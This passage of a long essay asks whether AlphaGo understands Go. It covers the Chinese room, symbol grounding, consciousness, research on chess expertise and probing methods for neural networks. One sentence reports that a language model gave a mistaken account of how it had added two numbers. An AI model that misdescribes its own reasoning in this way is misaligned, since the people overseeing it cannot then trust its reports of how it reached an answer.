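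Searle's answer assumes that he would understand whatever a process in his head understood. The computer scientist John McCarthy objected in his *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990) that a man who had memorised the rules would be doing what computers routinely do when they run an interpreter, a program that carries out another program's instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related point from the philosopher David Cole. If someone asks the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast, the answers won't describe Searle, because his memories and opinions play no part in producing them. If the same rulebook also covered Korean, the Korean answers might reveal a third set of memories.

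Likewise, a person who had memorised AlphaGo could not say which groups were alive, even if the calculation in their head distinguished living groups from dead ones well enough to win, so the person's ignorance is poor evidence about the calculation. But the systems reply removes Searle's reason for denying understanding without giving a reason to affirm it. Searle argues that his stomach also processes information under some description, and nobody thinks it understands anything. Supporters of the reply need a further condition that excludes stomachs, such as the causal use that functional-role theorists require.

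#### The robot reply

Other critics say that a computer could understand words if it were in a robot with cameras and limbs, because it could then connect the word for hamburger with hamburgers. Searle replied that the camera's signals would reach him in the room as more symbols, and that he would control the robot's arm without knowing it. Jerry Fodor objected that this shows only that connecting symbols to the world through a man in a room is the wrong kind of connection, and leaves open whether another kind would work.

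The reply matters less for understanding Go than for understanding hamburgers. During the match with Lee, a member of DeepMind's team placed AlphaGo's stones on the board. A camera and a robot arm could have done this without changing how well the program could identify safe groups of stones.

#### The connectionist reply

Schank's programs worked with symbols and rules that people had written. AlphaGo's networks belong to the connectionist tradition, in which many simple units pass numbers to each other and nobody writes the rules. Searle extended his argument to networks by imagining a gymnasium full of people who each do the work of some units. None of them understands Chinese, and he thinks it obvious that the gymnasium doesn't either. He had already answered a similar proposal, a program that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain, by imagining water pipes and valves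 in place of the cells.

Searle restated his case in Scientific American in 1990, and the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland replied in the same issue. They explained that people had expected a symbol-manipulating machine to pass the Turing test because a computer with enough memory and time can work out any output that depends on the input by rules. The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the Chinese room understands nothing, but they argued that this is because it performs the wrong kind of computation. They added that a whole brain understands English although no single nerve cell does. Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, likewise considers Searle's extension of his argument to neural networks a fallacy.

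For AlphaGo, the connectionist reply depends on the systems reply. Ordinary computer chips run its networks as arithmetic, and a person in a room could do the same arithmetic. If the person's ignorance showed that the whole system understands nothing, it would show the same about the networks. Without that argument, the remaining objection is the feeling that so much mechanical work could never produce understanding. The Churchlands compare this to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and decides that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but their frequency is far too low for anyone to see them. A calculation that takes 44 years to process a Go position once might similarly seem mindless because it is so slow. The comparison doesn't prove that the calculation understands anything, but it gives a reason to distrust the feeling that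 it couldn't.

Searle later put his wider argument more abstractly. He argued that programs consist of syntax (rules for handling symbols by their shape), that minds have semantics (their thoughts are about things), and that syntax is not enough for semantics, so programs are not enough for minds. The philosopher David Chalmers parodies this by arguing that recipes are only syntax, that syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and that following a recipe therefore cannot produce a crumbly cake. Running a program, like baking a cake, is a physical process with causes and effects. The parody counters the claim that no running program could have meaningful states, but it leaves open which causes and effects would give those states meaning.

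### What a Go stone refers to

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, which is the question of how symbols get their meaning. He asked how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese, since every definition would lead only to more unknown characters. The argument assumes that symbols can't get their meaning only from other meaningless symbols, and that a computer program connects its symbols only to each other. If both are true, the symbols mean nothing to the program. In AlphaGo, a high estimate of the chance of winning would be a number that leads only to other numbers, with no connection to winning.

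Lyre uses the example of DQN, an earlier DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games from pixels. In *Breakout*, the player uses a racket to bounce a ball against a wall and knock out its bricks. DQN learned to dig a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it, where it destroyed many bricks at once. People recognise rackets, balls and walls in the coloured blocks because they have seen real ones. DQN had only received pixels, so it seems to have lacked the concepts a person would use to describe this strategy.

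Lyre thinks this conclusion overlooks a distinction between two kinds of meaning. The word "tree" refers to trees, and no rule of grammar determines that it does. A knight in chess refers to nothing, and is a knight because it looks different from the other pieces and has a certain role under the rules. DQN could have the concept of a ball in this second sense if its higher layers contained a stable state for the moving block and linked that state to behaviour in regular ways, which researchers could check by analysing the network. Go stones are like the knight, since they stand for nothing outside the game. Lyre therefore argues that functional role supplies everything essential to their meaning within the game, and that AlphaGo's lack of contact with the world is no disadvantage here.

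This answers Harnad's argument only in part. The rules of Go give a stone the same role for every player, but the role of a state inside AlphaGo depends on its training. We therefore can't determine from the rules whether the network has a state that functions as the concept "alive". Finding out takes experiments like those on Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained on records of Othello, a simpler board game.

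Lyre's claim that the question of reference "does not arise at all" also goes too far. A stone refers to nothing, but a player who judges that the corner group is alive is thinking about that group. We can likewise ask what makes AlphaGo's activations about the stones on a particular board. The answer is simpler than it would be for hamburgers, because a list of the stones on the board and the recent moves, together with the rules and whose turn it is, includes almost everything that could affect who should win, while a written description of a hamburger leaves out its taste.

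### Whether playing Go takes a community

Lyre gives a different answer, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that no finite set of examples fixes a rule. A pupil taught to add two might write 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on correctly up to 1,000 and then continue with 1,004 and 1,008. Every number up to 1,000 fits both the teacher's rule and the pupil's. A second rule for applying the first would not help, because the pupil could misapply that one too. For Wittgenstein, a practice in which people train and correct one another determines what counts as correct.

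He illustrates this with a god who creates an exact copy of part of England in the wilderness, and lets it exist for two minutes. One of the people in it makes the same marks as an English mathematician doing a calculation. Wittgenstein asks whether this person is calculating, and Lyre takes his answer to be no, because the practice of mathematics does not surround those two minutes. Applied to AlphaGo, the argument is:

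1. Following a rule requires taking part in a shared practice.
2. Playing Go consists in following its rules.
3. AlphaGo takes no part in the practice of Go.
4. So AlphaGo does not play Go.

Lyre accepts that this follows from Wittgenstein's view. Go would then need social grounding, even though its stones refer to nothing. But he calls the view radical and does not fully commit to it. He assumes that, for practical purposes, a machine can know rules, since AlphaGo's programmers built the rules of Go into it.

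The third premise looks doubtful even by Lyre's own standards. He allows that translation programs such as Google Translate have an indirect social grounding, because they learn from texts written by members of a language community. By the same reasoning, the 2016 version of AlphaGo should have some indirect grounding, because it learned from games played by members of the Go community. Yet Lyre says that none of the Alpha programs has any grounding beyond functional role. That claim fits AlphaGo Zero much better, because it learned by playing against itself rather than from human games.

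AlphaGo has also influenced the practice. Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an enemy stone, on the fifth line from the edge. *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026) explains that professionals considered a shoulder hit that far from the edge bad play. AlphaGo had learned values through self-play that it could not have found in the human games, and the public reaction to the move then led to further changes in professional play. A follower of Wittgenstein can reply that a book of famous games also changes how people play but does not itself play Go. To count as a participant, AlphaGo would arguably have to accept corrections from other players and offer its own.

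In *Understanding AI* (2024), Lyre says that MuZero, a later DeepMind program, does not "play" chess, because today's systems do not take part in games as a shared, public activity. But he also describes social grounding as extending functional role from a system's internal workings to the part its behaviour plays in the world. If that is right, a program could have more or less social grounding, and one that taught pupils and discussed its mistakes with them would have more than AlphaGo did. The 2019 paper already treats grounding as a matter of degree, with separate scales for functional role, reference to the world and social practice.

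Even if AlphaGo does not play Go, it could still have some understanding of life and death. The argument concerns whether its outputs count as moves in a game. The absence of a community does not determine whether its estimates depend on what would happen to a group of stones.

### Whether Go is an easier case than language

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller turned the grounding problem into an argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers want to communicate with them:

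M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains the pairs that belong together. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. Their argument is:

1. Meaning connects expressions to something outside language.
2. A model that trains only on text receives expressions without anything outside language.
3. So the model cannot learn meaning from its training.

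In their main example, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in the messages, although it has never seen either island. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the people itself. It does well at small talk. But when the islander says a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, so it cannot give useful advice.

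Another of Bender and Koller's examples is closer to Go. They argue that a system trained on a huge amount of Java code, but never given the results of running it, could not learn to predict what a program will output. The equivalent in Go would be a network trained on written lists of moves without a board, rules or results. AlphaGo's value network, by contrast, learned from positions together with the results of games, and its search applied the rules to every move it considered. Positions, results and rules make up most of what Go notation leaves out, so the second premise fails for AlphaGo, at least for meaning within the game.

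One part of their definition still causes difficulty. Players sometimes make a move to find out how the opponent will defend, and a person who understands the move grasps this intention. AlphaGo was trained to predict moves and results, which might be possible without representing what a player is trying to do.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill challenge the argument for language too. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), they argue that much of a word's meaning comes from how its concept relates to other concepts, since many meaningful words refer to nothing. This resembles Lyre's account of the knight. Their argument is less convincing for a word like "salty", because someone could know how it relates to every other taste word without knowing what salt tastes like.

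Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), appeal instead to the history of words. A person who cannot tell elms from beeches can still refer to elms, because other speakers have used the word for those trees. A model's words might refer in the same way, since they come from people's texts. This is a good reply to the claim that the words lack reference, but it gives little reason to think the model understands them, because the person who cannot tell the trees apart doesn't understand much about elms.

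Many current models also train on pictures or on the results of running code, so the second premise no longer describes them exactly. Asking a model whether it understands doesn't help, because its answers can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2024 ChatGPT output a claim that it understood English words and then, in response to a question about Searle, a claim that it lacked genuine comprehension.

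The case for understanding is easier to make for Go than for language, because Go pieces don't have to refer to anything outside the game and AlphaGo learned from the consequences of moves as well as the moves themselves. Neither point shows that AlphaGo takes part in a shared practice, as Wittgenstein requires, or that it has conscious experience, as other arguments require.

### Whether understanding has to be conscious

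Searle's original Chinese room argument did not directly support a conclusion about consciousness, though it is often taken as an argument about it. By 2010 he described it as showing that running a program is not enough for consciousness or for intentionality, the property of being about something. He held that a state is about something in its own right only if it is at least potentially conscious. On this view, a computer's states are about something only because people interpret them that way.

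The philosopher David Bourget gives a more specific argument in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (2017). A person with no colour vision can believe that ripe tomatoes are red without really grasping it. Bourget considers two theories of grasping. On the inferential theory, grasping something means being able to draw the right conclusions from it. He prefers the phenomenal theory, on which it means having a conscious experience with the relevant content. The example favours the phenomenal theory, since a colour-blind scientist might draw every correct conclusion about red things and still seem to miss something. If understanding requires this kind of grasping, and AlphaGo has no experiences, then AlphaGo does not understand that a group is alive.

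Other cases count against the connection between understanding and conscious experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who hears the question "what is the sum of 5 and 7", has the experience of understanding a question about 10 and 14, and correctly answers 12. The person processes the right question even though the experience does not match it. The encyclopedia also mentions Daniel Tammet, who recites thousands of digits of pi and reports colours that reveal the next digit. Unconscious calculation may produce both the digits and the colours. Daniel Dennett objects more generally that Searle confuses a state being about something with a person being aware that it is.

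Redness may also be a special case, because people know it by seeing it. Life in Go is different, because a blind player who follows the game by touch and a sighted player can understand the same reason why a line of four is safe, although their experiences differ greatly. Bourget could answer that both players are conscious of that reason. The example therefore shows only that understanding does not require one particular kind of experience. It still makes the inferential theory more plausible for Go, because if a player could explain why the line lives, predict what would happen if a stone moved and apply the same reason to new shapes, it is hard to say what they would be missing.

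If understanding requires conscious experience, examining AlphaGo's activations cannot show that it understands Go, because nobody has established which activations, if any, would come with experience. Researchers can still test for the abilities on Hills's list, whichever side is right about consciousness.

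## What studies of human experts show about intuition

Many strong Go players, like Redmond, can't always say why they judge a position as they do. If AlphaGo's networks judge positions in a similar way, the fact that they don't give reasons is weaker evidence that they lack understanding. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgement mostly in chess, where ratings make it easy to compare players of different strengths.

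### Five seconds at a chessboard

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who first published his chess studies in 1946, compared how masters and weaker players think. According to *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973), he found no large difference in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. Masters considered better moves, while weaker players spent much of their time on bad ones.

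De Groot found that a memory test separated chess masters from weaker players. He showed players an unfamiliar position from a grandmaster game for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. Masters and grandmasters typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces on the right squares, and scores fell sharply below master level.

William Chase and Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, repeated the test at Carnegie Mellon University with a master, a good amateur (Class A in the American ratings) and a beginner. They used middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, some from real games and others with the pieces placed on random squares. The table shows the results after one five-second look. The figures for random boards are estimates that Gobet and Simon later read off the original graph.

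| Position | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real middle games | 16 pieces (62%) | 8 pieces (34%) | 4 pieces (18%) |
| Real games, no exchange under way | 81% | 49% | 33% |
| Random boards | 2 pieces | 2.5 pieces | 3 pieces |

The master's scores on random boards show that he didn't simply have a better memory. Chase and Simon added the positions in the second row because he had complained that he couldn't get the "sense" of a position in the middle of an exchange. He recognised four of those nine positions, but he recalled them hardly better than the others (83 per cent against 79). His advantage therefore didn't depend on remembering particular games, whereas the judgements of AlphaGo's early value network did.

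Later work found that the advantage doesn't vanish completely on random boards, and three players were too few to show that it did. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (1996), Gobet and Simon collected 13 experiments with short viewing times. In all but the 1973 study, the strongest group remembered more of the random boards than the weakest. If skill made no difference, a result this one-sided would occur about 17 times in 10,000. The effect is small, though, with an extra 400 rating points adding roughly one remembered piece on random boards and five on real ones. Gobet and Simon also checked whether masters merely guess more, and found that masters did not misplace more pieces than weaker players.

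### Chunks and templates

Chase and Simon explained the results by the limits of short-term memory, which they estimated holds about five items for experts and beginners alike. A master who remembers 20 pieces must then have grouped them into items of four or five pieces. They called each group a chunk. A reader does something similar by remembering a word instead of its separate letters.

To find out where one chunk ended and another began, Chase and Simon also had the players copy a position that stayed in view. Players rarely paused for more than two seconds between pieces they placed after a single glance, so the researchers treated a longer pause in the memory test as the boundary between two chunks.

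Simon also used chunks to explain intuition, as Gobet and Chassy describe in *Expertise and Intuition*. A player first finds a good move by slow reasoning, and after enough practice links it to the pattern of pieces that made it good. For example, a certain arrangement of pawns in front of the king might suggest sacrificing a bishop. When the player sees the pattern again, the move comes to mind without the reasoning. Simon thought this happened throughout a player's calculations, including in positions the player had only imagined.

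The chunks in the 1973 study were small, and critics doubted that four or five pieces could convey what a whole position was about. For *Templates in Chess Memory* (1996), Gobet and Simon showed players up to five positions in succession, for five seconds each, and the strong players recalled more pieces than a handful of small chunks would allow.

Gobet and Simon proposed that frequently recurring chunks grow into templates. A template has a fixed core, such as the pieces that nearly always stand on the same squares in a particular opening, and slots for details that vary. In CHREST, a computer model of the theory, learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds and filling a slot takes a quarter of a second. A master who recognises the template can therefore take in most of a position in one look. CHREST also explains experts' small advantage on random boards, because a player who knows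 more patterns will find one there by chance more often. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* describes the source of the experts' advantage as still under debate.

A related program, CHUMP, tested whether pattern recognition was enough to choose chess moves. It learned links between patterns and moves from master games, and in a new position it chose a move using the ones linked to the patterns it recognised. CHUMP could play without looking ahead, but it played badly. It did better in positions that required general judgement than in those that required exact calculation.

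### Simon and the Dreyfus brothers

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a specialist in operations research, agreed with Simon that expert intuition is fast, perceptual and the product of long practice, but disagreed about what the practice produces. In their account, a chess beginner follows rules about material and control of the centre. With experience, the player starts to notice features that depend on context, such as a weakness on the king's side, and later sees at once what a position is about. An expert simply sees which move to make. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992), they argue that rules and features of any kind play no role in this. Experience has changed the connections in the expert's brain, and they hold that these changes cannot be described at a higher level, such as by a list of patterns and moves.

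In *System 0*, Stuart Dreyfus (2014) objects that Chase and Simon studied the wrong skill. He accepts that chunks probably explain how masters rebuild positions, but says nobody spends years learning to do that, and that Chase and Simon were speculating when they extended the explanation to choosing moves. He also cites patients with amnesia who learned to read mirror writing without remembering the training sessions, which suggests that the brain stores skills separately from memories of facts and events. This evidence damages Simon's view less than Dreyfus supposes, because in Gobet's version of that view players are not conscious of how they learn and recognise chunks.

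Gobet and Chassy offer stronger evidence against a purely holistic theory. Chess masters remember slightly more of a random board than weaker players do, which such a theory has trouble explaining because a random board has no meaningful whole to perceive. Eye movements also suggest that players build their view of a position part by part. Gobet and Chassy conclude that experts do have large, "holistic" representations, but that local mechanisms construct them.

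The two sides have also argued about the role of calculation in chess. In an informal test by the Dreyfus brothers, an international master played a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers read aloud to him, and still more than held his own. Gobet and Chassy point to controlled experiments in which a distracting task made players choose clearly worse moves, and they accuse the brothers of neglecting the analytical part of chess. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*, reply that this is a caricature. They say that a master who is unsure calculates several moves ahead and then judges the resulting positions intuitively. Gobet, in *Concepts without intuition lose the game*, also holds that chess expertise combines intuition with deliberate search, so the remaining dispute is mainly about what intuition consists of.

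### Which view AlphaGo supports

AlphaGo resembles the master in Dreyfus and Rousse's reply, since its search looks ahead and its value network evaluates the positions the search reaches. It also fits Simon's idea that recognition suggests moves for a search to examine, so the combination of recognition and search doesn't favour either side. The difference lies in how the networks store what they have learned.

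On this point, AlphaGo is closer to the Dreyfus brothers. CHUMP kept its patterns and moves as separate entries that a programmer could read. AlphaGo's training changed millions of weights, and each weight contributes to the network's response to many positions. Stuart Dreyfus's own model of skill looks even more like AlphaGo. He thinks the brain does something similar to actor-critic learning, a method in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how well things will go. After each step, the system compares the critic's successive predictions:

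error = V(now) − [reward + V(next)]

V is the critic's prediction. If it is 0.7 before a move and 0.5 afterwards, with no reward in between, the error is 0.2, so the system lowers its estimate of the earlier position and makes the actor less likely to repeat the move. AlphaGo's policy and value networks correspond to the actor and critic, although DeepMind trained the value network on the final results of games rather than on differences between successive predictions.

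AlphaGo counts against some of what the brothers predicted in 1992. They thought a network would have to progress from rules and facts to holistic responses, as human learners do. Nobody taught AlphaGo Zero any principles of good play, although its search applied the rules. They also worried that networks trained on the same cases could respond completely differently to new ones. They retold what they call a legend about an army network that seemed to detect tanks hidden among trees but had learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. This worry is serious for networks in general, but in Go the consequences of moves limit how differently two strong players can generalise. That may be why AlphaGo Zero arrived at corner sequences that professionals already knew.

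We can't tell from AlphaGo's playing strength whether expert skill has a higher-level description. Its programmers did not give it a list of chunks, but training may still have produced features that correspond to living groups or ladders. If researchers found such features and showed that the network used them, the Dreyfus brothers would be wrong about this network, even though it learned in much the way they described. They could still be right about people, because AlphaGo shows only one way to acquire the skill.

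### When an intuition deserves trust

Falchi compared AlphaGo's networks to Kahneman's System 1, or fast thinking. The comparison doesn't show how good the networks' judgements are, because fast thinking, as Kahneman describes it, includes both expert intuition and heuristic intuition, which relies on rules of thumb (quoted in Fortune, 2017).

Kahneman became known for studying errors in intuitive judgement. Gary Klein, another psychologist, admired the intuition of experts such as fire commanders, who often choose the right action without comparing alternatives. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two agreed on when such judgements can be trusted. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have been able to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. People can feel sure of a judgement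 when neither condition holds, so confidence is a poor guide to whether the judgement is reliable.

Go easily meets the condition of regularity, since its rules don't change, chance plays no part and both players see the whole board. Feedback is less reliable. A player who misreads a local fight may lose the stones within a few moves, but a poor choice of direction in the opening may matter only a hundred moves later, and players can't tell from the final result which move was the mistake. Human players partly make up for this by reviewing their games with stronger players. AlphaGo Zero's network also learned from the search at every position, which served a similar purpose.

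Human experts can go wrong in a regular environment if they have had too little useful feedback. Gobet and Chassy describe a study of the chess ending in which a king and queen play against a king and rook. Even world-class grandmasters took on average four times as many moves as necessary to win this ending, which textbooks treat as elementary. Go professionals may have made the same errors as one another because their strong opponents had all learned the same standard corner sequences, so they got little feedback on whether those sequences were right. AlphaGo often left the sequences unfinished and benefited from playing elsewhere.

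AlphaGo was largely free of that problem because it tried out many more kinds of play. But its feedback came only from positions that arose in its training games, so Kahneman and Klein's conditions give no reason to trust the network on positions unlike those. The conditions also concern reliability, and a judgement can meet both of them even if the person or system making it has no idea why it is correct.

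### Whether people know why they judge as they do

Go programs descended from AlphaGo provide little explanation for their moves. *How to Make AlphaGo's Children Explainable* (Park, 2022) quotes two Go specialists, Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, who write that such a program can give only a probability of winning and perhaps an estimate of the score. It can also show the line of play it predicts, but how much a person learns from this depends on the person.

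The reasons people give for their judgements may be wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right much more often than the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no access to the causes of their judgements and instead offer whatever explanation seems plausible.

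Stuart Dreyfus says that experts may invent rules when questioned and sincerely believe that they follow them. Chase and Simon measured chess players' pauses and glances partly because they thought players probably couldn't observe their own perception of the board. Language models can also misdescribe how they reached an answer. One gave a mistaken account of how it had added two numbers.

It would therefore be unfair to deny AlphaGo understanding only because it can't report how it reached a judgement, since Nisbett and Wilson found that people often can't do so reliably either. But a player who gives a false answer to "How did you come to think the group was alive?" might still correctly answer "Why is the group alive?", which is a question about the board. For instance, the player could point to the two moves that would each divide the group's space, and anyone could check that answer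 by playing out the variations.

Hills's list concerns reasons of this kind about the board. Most strong players can give at least some of these reasons, but AlphaGo can't put any into words, so the comparison with people answers only part of the objection.

### AlphaGo's search as imagination

Experts also imagine what would happen if they made a move. In *Insightful artificial intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Marta Halina uses standards from comparative psychology, the study of animal minds, to ask whether AlphaGo does this too. These psychologists have to judge creatures that can't explain themselves, so their methods are useful for machines.

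In one of their tests, food hangs from a perch on a long string. Some ravens solve it on the first trial by pulling up a length of string, standing on it and pulling again. One bird repeated the sequence at least five more times without a mistake until it reached the food. Researchers who credit the bird with insight think it went through the actions in its mind before performing them. According to Halina, this kind of insight relies on the abilities to build scenarios in the mind and to understand objects in general terms that carry over to new situations.

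Halina argues that AlphaGo has the first ability. Its search tries out moves without committing to them and rejects those that lead to bad positions. It can also find good moves that its training did not favour. If the most-visited move does not have the highest average value, the program keeps searching. She thinks this fits the philosopher Daniel Dennett's description of creatures that test hypotheses internally before acting on them.

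The comparison holds for the function of the search, but AlphaGo had an easier task than the raven. The programmers gave it the rules, so it could compute exactly which position a move would produce. An animal has to learn how string behaves, and its expectations may be wrong. Hamrick's *Analogues of mental simulation and imagination in deep learning* reviews methods that are closer to the animal's case in that they learn their models of the world from data.

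Halina denies that AlphaGo has the second ability. All of its input describes a standard game on a 19 by 19 board, in which White gets 7.5 points for moving second. In Tibetan Go, a player who occupies all four corner points gets extra points. In bangneki, a Korean variant, the loser pays a fixed stake for every ten points of the margin. People who know ordinary Go can usually adapt to such changes once they hear the rule, but Halina says AlphaGo can't play these variants successfully.

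Bangneki shows why her explanation is convincing. AlphaGo was trained to predict who would win, regardless of the margin, so its value network would rate a one-point win and a thirty-point win as equally good. Programmers could change how the search scores a finished game, and the rollouts would then reflect the new rule. But the value network would still judge positions by the old rule until someone retrained it. AlphaGo's search could therefore adapt to a changed rule more easily than its intuition could.

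An animal or a machine shouldn't be judged by one success. A New Caledonian crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food from a tube. The case for insight is weaker because she sometimes bent one end of a tool and then tried to use the other, and because researchers later found that wild crows of her species make hooked tools anyway. Changing the rules of Go would similarly test whether AlphaGo's good play comes from a wider grasp of the situation.

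### Practice and second thoughts

AlphaGo needed far more practice than people do. Simon and Chase estimated that reaching a high level in chess takes about 10,000 hours, or ten years of intense work. According to Halina, the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol trained on at least 100 million games. A person who played one-hour games without a break would need over 11,000 years to play that many.

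Part of the difference arises because Go pupils learn from teachers and from proverbs such as "the second line is the route to defeat", which summarise the experience of generations of players. This saves time, but it can stop players from considering good moves. AlphaGo sometimes crawled repeatedly along the second line and did well. The amount of practice is therefore better evidence about how a player learns than about what the player has learned. It still suggests that people bring general concepts to the game that AlphaGo lacked.

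People can also reflect on a judgement. A master who feels that an attack should work, but can't find the winning move, may ask what the feeling depends on and notice that one defender prevents the attack from working. AlphaGo's search can similarly overrule the policy network's initial judgement, as it did with move 37, but it corrects the choice of move without identifying the cause of the network's error. The weights stay fixed during a match, so the network would make the same initial judgement if the position came up again. AlphaGo Zero's network did learn from such corrections during training, though it couldn't put them into words.

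Egri-Nagy and Törmänen point out that a perfect player would give every position a winning probability of 0, 50 (for a draw) or 100 per cent, so any other figure, including one from AlphaGo, reflects uncertainty. A human player can often say what they are unsure about, such as whether a corner group is alive, but an estimate of 60 per cent doesn't show whether the doubt comes from that group, a fight elsewhere or the position as a whole.

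## Finding human concepts inside game-playing networks

The activations behind a network's estimate of its chance of winning may contain more information than the estimate itself. If a Go network distinguishes living groups from dead ones when it computes the estimate, its activations should reflect the difference. Researchers look for such differences by training a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen property of the position from the activations alone. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to look for human chess concepts in a network that had never trained on a human game, and found many.

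### How a linear probe works

The simplest probes are linear. They multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and add a constant:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations in one layer, w is the list of the probe's weights and b is the constant. Suppose a layer has only three activations, and a researcher wants to predict whether a group is alive. The probe has w = (0.5, −1, 1.5) and b = −1. In one position the activations are (2, 0, 1), so the score is 1 + 0 + 1.5 − 1 = 1.5. A positive score means "alive". In another position they are (1, 2, 0), so the score is 0.5 − 2 + 0 − 1 = −2.5, which means "dead". A standard formula, the logistic function, converts these scores into probabilities of about 82 and 8 per cent that the group is alive.

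The researcher finds values for w and b by taking positions whose correct labels are known and adjusting the probe until its predictions match those labels as closely as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on new positions. Beckmann and Queloz explain that if the probe succeeds, the network has placed inputs with the property on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations and inputs without it on the other.

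Researchers keep probes simple to avoid trivial successes, as *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains. A large enough probe could itself compute which groups are alive from any complete description of the board, so its success would not be evidence about the network.

### Ruling out easier explanations

Even a linear probe can succeed on the raw input, before the network has computed anything. For example, one concept in the AlphaZero study is the difference between the number of pawns each player has. The chess input contains one grid for each player's pawns, with a 1 on every square where a pawn stands. A probe trained on these grids can compute the difference exactly by giving each square of one grid a weight of +1 and each square of the other a weight of −1. Finding the same number in a later layer would show only that the network had kept that information.

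Whether a bishop can capture the queen is harder to detect from the raw board with a linear probe. The two pieces must stand on the same diagonal with nothing between them, and a weighted sum of separate squares can't express that combination. If a linear probe does badly on the raw board but well on a later layer, the network has done some of the combining. This makes some of the information about the position easier to extract, which is what a probe measures, but it adds no new information, because everything in the network's activations comes from the input.

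Researchers also compare the trained network with an untrained one, because even random weights combine information from different squares of the board. Among thousands of these random combinations, a probe may find a few that happen to help it detect a concept.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang added another check, the control task, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They were studying language models, where a common test was to predict a word's part of speech from the activations. In a control task, each distinct word gets a random label instead, and the researcher trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe that predicts them well has probably memorised them word by word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the resulting measure:

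selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scored 95 per cent on parts of speech and 90 per cent on random labels would have a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 95 per cent would be weak evidence about the language model. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks that reached similar accuracy on parts of speech. They compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials, rather than to thermometers, as earlier researchers had.

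Control tasks also have a weakness. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74 per cent on random labels, about 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The measure assumes that activations don't help a probe predict random labels. But a language model's activations usually identify the word, so even a simple probe can attach a label to it.

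### AlphaZero at chess

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero for a million steps, starting from random weights. It learned only from games against itself, and nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. Finding human concepts in it is therefore more informative than finding them in the 2016 AlphaGo, whose policy network imitated human players and could have picked up their concepts that way. The researchers examined only the network, without the tree search. It has 20 blocks of layers followed by separate outputs for move probabilities and the expected outcome of the game.

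The researchers define a concept as a function that turns a position into a number. Some functions return only 1 or 0, such as one that checks whether the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop. Others return a count or a score. Many came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for material (the value of the pieces), mobility, king safety, threats and space. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves.

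The researchers took 100,000 games from ChessBase, an archive of human games, and removed duplicate positions. They used these games only to test the network. They trained probes for numerical concepts on 100,000 positions and tested them on 30,000 new ones. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of "yes" and "no" positions so that a probe couldn't do well by always giving the more common answer.

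The probes were also sparse. Training minimised the sum

prediction error + λ|w|

where |w| is the total size of the weights and λ sets how heavily they count. This pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe has to manage with relatively few activations.

McGrath and colleagues trained a new probe for every concept at every layer in a series of snapshots from AlphaZero's training, and graphed the scores in "what–when–where plots". Layer 0 is the raw board and step 0 is the untrained network, so the plots include comparisons with both. A third comparison used random labels, on which the probes scored zero everywhere. This is less reassuring if every position had its own independent label, because no position appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe that had memorised labels would also have scored zero.

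For many concepts, probe scores were low on the raw board and in the network until about 32,000 training steps. After that point in training, scores rose steeply from one layer to the next in the early layers and levelled off, usually by layer 10. In the fully trained network, probes could predict many concepts with high but not perfect accuracy.

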